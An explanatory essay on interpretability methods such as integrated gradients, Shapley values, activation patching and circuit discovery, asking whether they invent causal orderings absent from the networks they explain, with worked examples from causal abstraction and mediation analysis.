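# Do attribution methods in interpretability manufacture a causal order the network lacks?

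## What it means for a network to have a causal order

Attribution methods try to explain why a neural network produced a particular output by scoring how much each input, or each part inside the network, contributed to it. Some methods only highlight the words or pixels with the highest scores. Others connect the high-scoring parts with arrows and present them as a chain of causes leading to the output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, disagree about how much of such a chain exists in the network. Some of it may come from the analyst, who has to choose a reference input to compare against, decide which parts to treat as single units, and often trace a simplified copy of the network.

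Investigations of misbehaving AI systems now rely on accounts of this kind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations at the AI company Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which factors in its context drove the decision.

### One pass through a language model

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, and passes the results through simple nonlinear functions, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They come in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers.

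Most recent work on the subject concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

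Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight on every token so far, then adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens, so the position of "is" can receive information from the position of "Dallas". An MLP layer works on one position at a time and might take in the representation of a city and add that of its state. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for each possible next token, and here it answers "Austin". The full computation from tokens to probabilities is one forward pass.

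### Setting a variable by hand

Each number in the forward pass is computed by an exact formula, so a network translates easily into a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation giving each one's value in terms of others. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) regards this translation as trivial, since the architecture already supplies the equations. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a chosen value and run the rest of the calculation to see what changes. The model can be drawn as a causal graph, with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that this graph is complete for a neural network, in that it fully explains how any input becomes an output, which no one can claim for a graph of the economy or the brain.

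*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 match and 0 if they differ. B2 does the same for A3 and A4, and the output C is 1 if B1 and B2 match and 0 if they differ. When all four inputs are 0, B1, B2 and C are all 1. If we then intervene to set B2 to 0, B1 is still 1, so they no longer match and C falls to 0. A3 and A4 stay at 0, because the intervention cuts the arrows into B2 and changes nothing upstream. If we set C to 0 instead, B2 stays at 1. This asymmetry is why the arrow points from B2 to C.

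*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general definition. Let F_X be the equation that computes X. Y is a parent of X if F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y′) for some setting z of all the other variables and some pair of values y and y′. One such setting is enough, however rarely it occurs in practice.

Watching a network run cannot replace intervening on it. The philosopher James Woodward gives the reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, with two small systems of equations. In the first,

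Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V,

where U and V stand for outside influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The pair made up of Y = aX + U and Z = dX + W has exactly the same solutions as the original pair, so no record of X, Y and Z, however long, can separate them. They part company only when someone sets Y by hand. In the original system Z then moves by c for every unit of change in Y, and in the rewritten one it does not move at all. Put "Dallas" for X, "Texas" for Y and "Austin" for Z, and the difficulty for interpretability is plain. An activation that stands for Texas may appear every time the model answers "Austin" without being on the way to the answer.

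Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, which are not causal at all. This argument affects whether we should call these explanations causal, but most of the dispute about order remains. Woodward's entry describes a "setting intervention", which amounts to replacing one equation with a constant. It requires no physical process that could bring the change about, so it makes sense for a mathematical object too.

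### Wiring, function and report

"Order" can mean several things, and arguments about attribution often shift from one meaning to another. The wiring order is the order in which the architecture computes its values. Haiku computes its first layer before its second and its second before its third, whether it is writing a poem or answering a question about Dallas.

The functional order describes which intermediate results the network uses to produce which later ones. To answer the Dallas question, a person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have seen so many similar sentences in training that "Dallas" and "capital" together lead straight to "Austin", without the intermediate step of Texas. The wiring allows both routes, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both in this case.

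The reported order is the chain of steps that an explanation presents to its reader, here Dallas → Texas → Austin.

Within one forward pass, a network's wiring forms an acyclic graph because each layer takes input only from earlier ones. A change in layer 20 therefore cannot affect layer 10. Recurrent networks do have loops, but these disappear when the network is redrawn as a sequence of time steps. An attribution result that contradicted the wiring would be easy to catch, but the same wiring permits many functional orders, and a mistake about which one the network follows is harder to catch.

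In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network with a single hidden layer adds three numbers and always gets the right total. One hidden value, L3, might hold the sum of the first two numbers, to which the network then adds the third. A researcher can test this by running the network on 1, 3, 5 and on 4, 5, 6, then copying L3 from the second run into the first. If the guess is right, the first run now adds its own 5 to 4 + 5 and returns 14. If L3 instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the same swap gives 1 + 11, or 12. The two networks could have the same wiring and give the same output for every input, and only the intervention would distinguish them.

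Strong connections are also a poor guide to function. Components of a transformer interact through the residual stream, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can join components that never interact on the text the model actually processes. Millière and Buckner similarly warn in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* against inferring the flow of information from a picture of attention weights, since experimenters can switch off many attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) with little visible effect on performance.

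### Three ways to get the order wrong

The claim that attribution methods "manufacture" a causal order is vague until we specify a mistake that someone could check for. It could refer to any of three such mistakes.

An explanation can include a step that the network does not use. If the model had answered from memory alone, Dallas → Texas → Austin would be such an error, however plausible it looked. Lindsey and colleagues concede that some of the indirect, multi-step effects in their graphs "may not even exist" in the underlying model. Researchers can test a step by changing it directly in the original network and seeing whether the later steps respond as the chain predicts.

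An explanation can also omit a step that the network uses. Mueller traces some of these omissions to the usual test for causes, in which researchers remove one part and check whether the output changes. If two parts are each sufficient for the answer, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test misses both unless researchers remove them together. But every readable explanation leaves out small contributions. An omission is an error only when the explanation attributes the missing part's effect to something else or implies that the part had none.

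The remaining error is to present parallel or mutual influence as a chain. If the two-step route and the shortcut both feed the answer, a single chain through Texas omits the shortcut, even though every step in the chain is real. Researchers can look for a second route by holding the Texas activations fixed and changing Dallas. If the answer still shifts, some of Dallas's influence bypasses those activations.

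Even in a network without loops, an analyst can create mutual influence by grouping units. Suppose someone gives the label "Texas" to both a unit in layer 5 and a unit in layer 15, and a "capital" unit in layer 10 takes input from the first and feeds the second. Texas then influences capital, and capital influences Texas. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that simplifying a causal model generally creates cycles, even where the original had none. In networks with real feedback, mutual influence can arise without any grouping. A talk abstract from the AAP Conference (2026), a philosophy meeting, contrasts the one-way dependence of classical computation with recurrent networks, whose states may depend on each other.

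Even when each arrow in a chain has passed its own test, the first step may not affect the last. Mueller illustrates this with a story that goes back to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been fine anyway. Mueller expects the same thing to be common in neural networks, where many paths usually bypass any single unit. Showing that Dallas affects the answer by way of Texas therefore requires a test of the whole route, not just separate evidence for Dallas → Texas and Texas → Austin.

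### Is there one right answer?

Researchers in the causal abstraction programme, which tests whether a simple algorithm correctly summarises a network's workings, hold that interventions on an exactly known system reveal real causal structure. Geiger and colleagues stress that experimenters can measure and set every variable in a network with "perfect precision and accuracy", which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. Tests can therefore show that a claim about the network's internal steps is false, and they give some reason to believe a claim that passes.

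In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) doubt that the tests pick out a single explanation. They exhaustively searched small networks and found incompatible explanations that all passed perfectly. If that holds more widely, the order an analyst reports may depend on which explanation they happened to try.

Interventionist philosophers such as Woodward hold a third view, that a causal claim can be sound but is always relative to a contrast and a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the effect of X on Y as the value Y would take with X set to x, minus the value it would take with X set to x′, in given background circumstances. For example, setting an activation that represents Texas to zero and setting it to the value it would have for a city in California are different contrasts, and they can give different answers that are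 both correct.

Interventionists disagree about how far causation is relative to the choice of variables. Woodward's 2003 definition of a cause was relative to a chosen set of variables, but in 2008 he removed that condition from the most general notion of cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends the 2003 version.

The matching circuit shows why the choice of variables matters, because Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe it in a second set of variables. They rename B1 as D1 and replace B2 with D2, which records whether B1 and B2 match. No information is lost, since D1 and D2 together determine B2. In the new description, D2 depends directly on the four inputs, C copies D2, and no arrow runs from D1 to C. With all inputs at 0, setting D1 to 0 leaves C at 1, but setting B1 to 0 makes C fall to 0, even though D1 is B1 under another name.

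The two graphs differ in what an intervention holds fixed. Setting B1 leaves B2 unchanged, while setting D1 leaves D2 unchanged, which in the old variables means also flipping B2. Both graphs are correct, but an arrow from B1 to C is true in one and has no counterpart in the other. The reported order therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of variables, as skeptics suspect. But once the variables and the contrast are chosen, the circuit determines what happens to C, and an analyst who predicts otherwise is wrong.

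## Path attribution: how the baseline and the path divide the credit

In the matching circuit, each intervention changed a single variable, so the cause of the change in output was clear. A whole prediction is harder to explain because many variables change at once. A photograph differs from a black image in thousands of pixels, and an analyst who wants a score for every pixel has to divide one change in output among all of them. Path attribution methods do this by moving gradually from a baseline, such as the black image, to the actual input and recording how much each pixel or other variable contributes along the way.

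### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the best-known of these methods, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of variable i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The first factor is the difference between the variable's actual value and its baseline value. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) gives a point on the straight line between the two inputs, with the baseline at α = 0 and the actual input at α = 1. At each point, the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ alone increases slightly. The integral averages that derivative along the line. Software approximates it by averaging the derivatives at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

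The derivative at the input would take less computation, but it can miss the input's contribution because network outputs often level off. For example, F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Integrated gradients instead averages the derivative along the line from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

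The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the entire change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require "implementation invariance", which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. Of the two adding networks described earlier, one starts by summing the first two numbers and the other by summing the last two. With a baseline of zeros and the input 1, 3, 5, both get the scores 1, 3 and 5. Scores on inputs therefore cannot reveal the functional order, and anyone who infers a sequence of internal steps from a heat map has added that sequence themselves. Path methods do involve a different order, the one in which the variables change between the baseline and the input.

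### Dividing the credit for a product

Suppose f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁. On the straight path from baseline to input, both derivatives equal α, the fraction of the path covered. Their average over the path is 1/2, so each variable scores 1/2.

Other paths are possible, and the general formula covers them all:

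PathIGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α))/∂γᵢ(α)] × [dγᵢ(α)/dα] dα.

Here γ(α) is the position on the path, the first factor is the output's sensitivity to variable i at that point, and the second is how fast variable i is changing there. On a straight path the second factor is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

If x₁ changes first, it moves from 0 to 1 while x₂ is still 0, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 throughout and x₁ gets a score of 0. Then x₂ moves while x₁ is 1, and gets a score of 1. If x₂ changes first, the scores are reversed. A curved path can produce any split in between. If we draw the path in a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. All these splits satisfy completeness.

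The function f multiplies x₁ and x₂ in a single step, and swapping them leaves f unchanged. Neither comes first in f, so any ranking of the two is due to the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by appealing to symmetry. If two variables are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the baseline and the input, they should get equal scores, and the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function. Symmetry is a good reason to reject the two extreme paths here, but it is a rule about fair scoring, and its justification doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

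Averaging over several paths can also treat symmetric variables alike. To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, we switch the variables one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones, record how much the output changes at each switch, and average each variable's changes over every possible order. With n variables there are n! orders, so SHAP, a popular family of attribution tools, usually relies on approximations. For the product there are only two orders, with scores (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each variable again gets 1/2.

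Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation do not always agree. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). x₁ is always the smaller on the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley calculation averages over both orders of switching the variables from baseline to input. The second switch always raises the output from 0 to 1, so each variable gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues write of this example that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

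Changing the baseline can matter even more. If the path for the product starts from (0, 1), the output still rises from 0 to 1, but x₁ gets all the credit whether the path is straight or stepwise, because x₂ already has its final value. Both (0, 0) and (0, 1) pass the common check that the baseline's output is close to zero.

### What stands for absence

A baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information, and for images the usual choice is black, with every pixel set to zero. A pixel that is black in the image then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, however much the network relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with an image of a killer whale, whose black parts get no credit. Its other example is a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar would get no credit for the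 model's prediction of danger.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the image gives more credit to fine detail, because blurring barely changes smooth areas. Random noise can match some pixels by chance, and those pixels then get little or no credit. Expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data. This reduces the effect of any one baseline, but the analyst must still choose the distribution to draw from.

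The points between the baseline and the input are also a problem, because the network may never have seen anything like them in training. Its derivatives there may therefore reveal little about how it handles real images. The midpoint between a real X-ray and a black image is a dim X-ray, and the midpoint between two patients' X-rays looks like a double exposure. Stepwise paths produce images with some pixels from the input and the rest from the baseline.

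Language models raise the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each word's representation with a vector of zeros, because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that models which write one token at a time are never trained to treat zeros as missing information. It uses a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked words, so its mask token is a trained representation of "no information at this position" that most current language models lack.

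*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares baselines on three kinds of medical image. One is oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet, where disease can show up as an absence of normal pressure. The baselines included a healthy version of each patient's image, produced with a generative model. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked as diseased, so lower is better.

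| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Scores averaged over 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Average of all healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Healthy version of the same image (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Each of the first three baselines does best on a different data set. A healthy version of the patient's own image beats them on every data set, but part of its lead comes from the formula. Wherever the healthy version matches the original, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so the score must be zero. If the network relied on a hospital's watermark and the healthy version kept the watermark, the map would not show that reliance.

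Geiger, Wagner and colleagues found a hint of this gap between what doctors mark and what the network uses. They took the scores from the zero baseline, kept only those inside the marked region, and replaced pixels in order of score. The classifier's confidence should have collapsed quickly if the marked region held the evidence, but it did not on any of the data sets. Either the classifier uses information outside the region, or replacing pixels disrupts its predictions by making the images unnatural. The researchers could not tell which from this experiment.

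The effect of the baseline also depends on the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three paths with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the DiffID score, where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients, which follows a straight path, scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. A path that adds coarse structure before fine detail scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314 on the same baselines. The blurred copy was the best baseline for the straight path and the worst for the coarse-to-fine path.

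Some methods look much more stable when the baseline changes. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) modifies integrated gradients and tests twelve baselines. On one network, a deletion score stayed between 0.5368 and 0.5381 for baselines of zeros, ones, a random colour, the average colour and the median colour. But on another network, a measure of how much the explanation shifts when the input changes slightly was 1.07 with zeros and 2.74 with the average colour. Steady scores also do not prove that the explanations agree, because two different heat maps can have the same score.

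### A system whose equations are known

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for photographs. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from the study of convection that are a standard example of chaos. They trained a small network to forecast the system's three values, x, y and z, 0.25 time units ahead from their current values. Its forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999).

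Because they had the true equations, they could compute the derivatives of the real system and put them into the attribution formulas in place of the network's own. This gave three reference answers:

- the plain derivative, which is a measure of sensitivity;
- the derivative multiplied by the current state, which implicitly compares that state with zero;
- the derivative integrated along a straight path from the system's average state.

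Each family of methods agreed best with the reference built from its own formula. For most methods, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with mismatched ones. The signs of the scores were less sensitive to the formula, agreeing 90% to 100% of the time for matched pairs and 65% to 76% for mismatched ones.

The high correlations are evidence that the network learned much of the system's real behaviour, but they do not show which formula an analyst should use, since each reference has the corresponding formula built in. One of the Lorenz equations, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z, contains the product from the worked example, and knowing that equation exactly does not tell us how to divide the credit for xy between x and y. Good predictions also do not guarantee good explanations. The study found that the explanations matched their references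 least well in the stable regions, where the network forecast best.

### The impossibility theorem

People often want to use a score to predict what would happen if a variable changed. A loan applicant might see a positive score for income and conclude that earning more would help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

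Suppose two models each take one variable, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires that x get a score of 1 in each model. But a small increase in x above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

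The theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. There are two further conditions:

- The variable takes continuous values, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small neighbourhood of the input that the question is about.
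- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores alone. Let the rule's specificity be its worst-case chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. Then

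specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof works like the one-variable example: keep the behaviour near the input fixed and bend the model elsewhere until the score comes out at any value you like.

This is a worst-case result, so the methods might have done better on trained networks. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of eight data sets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in nearly all the experiments. For integrated gradients, a baseline of zeros was generally worse than one that set every variable to its minimum.

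The theorem leaves several ways to find out how a model behaves near an input. In a linear model, the scores are enough. For very small changes, the plain derivative is reliable, and extra knowledge about the data or the training method could make the other methods reliable too. One can also always change the variable and run the model again. For detecting whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of cases with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too steeply. The theorem rules out inferring the model's nearby behaviour from the scores in general, but it does not show that the scores are wrong as a breakdown of F(x) − F(x′). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once,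 but integrated gradients meets both of its requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a separate problem, in which correlated variables swap ranks from one model to the next. In one experiment, small random changes to the attention weights of DistilBERT, a compact language model, produced ten variants. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% swapped ranks in more than a tenth of comparisons, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped in half. Since the variants are different networks, some of these swaps may reflect real differences between them.

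### Does the baseline just state the question?

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that disagreement between baselines is not a problem, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. Their network receives a map of the year's temperatures and estimates the global average with natural variability removed. For a simulated 2022, it gives 15.4°C.

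With a baseline of zeros, the attribution explains why the network gives 15.4°C for 2022 rather than 0°C, and the credit goes mostly to the warmth of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, for which the network gives 14.1°C, the attribution explains why 2022 was 1.3°C warmer. The Himalayas, eastern Asia and the Southern Ocean then stand out, while much of the deep tropics no longer does. With a 2025 baseline, it explains why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and with one from the end of the century, why 2022 was 2.6°C cooler. Even a linear model needs a baseline, since the contribution of xᵢ is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the variable's weight and x′ᵢ is its baseline value.

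This defence succeeds within limits, and it fits the interventionist view that causal claims are relative to a contrast. But it requires the analyst to state the baseline and the reader to want that comparison. For example, few climate scientists would ask why a temperature is 15.4°C rather than 0°C, even though the question is clear.

The choice of path is harder to defend this way, because the same "why this and not that?" question applies to every path with the same baseline and input. Stepwise paths can still be read as a series of experiments. In the product example, changing x₁ first measures its effect while x₂ is 0, and changing it second measures its effect while x₂ is 1. The results, 0 and 1, are both correct. If the variables really change in a known order, that order is a good reason to prefer one path. But pixels and words usually reach a network together, and then nothing about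 the input favours any particular order.

The straight path does not correspond to any such experiment, and it also depends on how we measure the variables. Suppose we record u = x₁² in place of x₁, so that the product becomes √u × x₂. The baseline is still (0, 0) and the input still (1, 1), but the straight path now gives u a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3, although only the scale of the first variable has changed. The symmetry argument no longer applies, because u and x₂ are not interchangeable. Image files usually store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so a path that is straight in pixel values is curved in the amount of light.

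How much the path matters depends on how strongly the variables interact. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, every path gives the same scores. The climate network is close to additive, and Mamalakis and colleagues found that integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same. For the product, the interaction is f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1, which is the entire effect. It belongs to x₁ and x₂ jointly, and an analyst can report it that way. Splitting it into two scores requires a convention that the function does not determine.

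## Causal mediation and patching: why the direction of the swap matters

While path attribution divides credit among inputs, causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. In a neural network, researchers do this by copying activations from one run into another. The resulting split can depend on which run they copy from, because of the same kind of interaction that made the credit for a product hard to divide.

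### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose X affects Y both directly and through a mediator M. Let M(x) be the value M takes when we set X to x, and let Y(x, m) be the value Y takes when we set X to x and M to m. When X goes from 0 to 1, there are three effects to measure:

- the total effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0));
- the natural direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0));
- the natural indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

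*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) defines the direct effect by changing X while keeping M at its old value. It defines the indirect effect by keeping X at 0 while giving M the value it would have had if X had changed.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not necessarily in a nonlinear one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If X stands for the drug, M for the aspirin and Y for recovery, then M = X and Y = X × M. Taking the drug changes Y from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. But the direct effect (the drug without aspirin, 1 × 0) and the indirect effect (aspirin without the drug, 0 × 1) are both 0.

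We could instead measure the indirect effect with X already at 1. That gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 1, because a patient on the drug stops recovering if we take away the aspirin. The direct effect with M already at 1 is also 1. So we can correctly split the total of 1 into either 0 direct and 1 indirect, or 1 direct and 0 indirect. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the part that can be counted as either effect a "mediated interaction" and consider the choice of where to count it somewhat arbitrary in many contexts.

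The names for these effects also vary. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with X at 1. Two analysts could therefore report natural indirect effects of 0 and 1 for the same patient without either making a mistake.

### From patients to prompts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these definitions to gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect, measured as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

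To measure the direct effect around a neuron, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. To measure the indirect effect through it, they keep "nurse" but give the neuron its value from the "man" run. Researchers now call this kind of copying "activation patching."

Mediation effects are easier to measure in networks than in medicine. To measure a drug's indirect effect, doctors would need to know how a patient would do without the drug but with as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Doctors can rarely observe the same patient both with and without treatment, but a researcher can run the same sentence through a network as often as necessary. The researcher still has to choose whether to count the interaction as part of the direct or the indirect effect.

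How much that matters depends on the units. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total, which is what happens when there is little interaction. The sum of the heads' separate effects was also within 11.3% of the effect of patching them all together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. Ten neurons that each raised the ratio by 60% would have separate effects adding up to 6, but together they would multiply it by about 110. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results hold under other measures.

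In 2022 Meng and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, to look for facts inside language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the normal run into the noisy one, usually for several neighbouring layers at once, and measures how much of the probability returns. Averaged over many facts, early to middle MLP layers had the largest effects, at the last token of the subject.

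### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions for the swap. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether the answer "Rome" comes back. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether "Rome" disappears. Causal tracing is a form of denoising.

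The two directions match the two versions of the indirect effect. If X is 0 for the corrupted prompt and 1 for the clean one, denoising M measures Pearl's version, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Noising M measures the drop in output with X at 1, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is the other version. For the patient with the aspirin, denoising the mediator gives 0 and noising it gives 1. By choosing a direction, the analyst also decides whether to count the interaction as part of the mediator's effect.

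The same thing happens when two components, A and B, feed a third, C. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows what happens to C when we patch A alone.

| How C depends on A and B | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C is 1 only if both are 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR: C is 1 if either is 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Sum: C = A + B | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
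| Chain: B copies A, and C copies B | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

If two components act as an AND gate, noising either one destroys the output, but denoising only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. If they act as an OR gate, noising only one has no effect because the other is enough to produce the output, and denoising either one restores it. Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient (Heimersheim and Nanda), and neither property implies the other.

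In a chain, both tests find both components. Comparing the two directions therefore separates a chain from a pair of parallel causes joined by AND or OR. It separates a chain from a sum less cleanly, because both tests also find both parts of a sum. The size of the effect helps here, since each link of a chain accounts for all of the change and each part of a sum accounts for only some of it.

These tests still do not show which link comes first. To find out, we can noise A while holding B at its clean value, then noise B while holding A clean. If the chain runs from A through B to C, the output survives the first intervention but is lost in the second.

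Real chains are rarely this simple, because most steps have other inputs. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". When random words serve as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. An analyst who relied on denoising alone would describe a two-step computation as one step.

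An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching lets the new activation reach only one chosen component, so it can distinguish two structures that otherwise look the same. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B takes A as input and strengthens or weakens the signal. The idea goes back to Pearl's path-specific effects. Components on the chosen path receive the new values of their inputs along that path and the old values of everything else. To isolate the route through Texas in the Dallas example, we would change the city so that the later steps receive the new state but still receive the original city.

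The choice of prompts matters as well as the direction, because patching can miss a step that both prompts share. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the parts of the model that process the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian finds parts that process the language. Changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses any part that registers that the answer should be a country, because both prompts need it.

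### Sorting the connections in GPT-2

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used patching to draw whole graphs. Its procedure, ACDC, starts at the output and corrupts each incoming connection to see whether the output changes. It keeps the connections that matter and repeats the test on the components they come from.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when two causes are joined by OR. Corrupting the first cause doesn't change the output, so the search discards it. The output then depends entirely on the second, which the search keeps. If the search had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first and discarded the second. In this case the method manufactures part of the answer, because the two causes play the same role in the network and only the search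 order distinguishes them.

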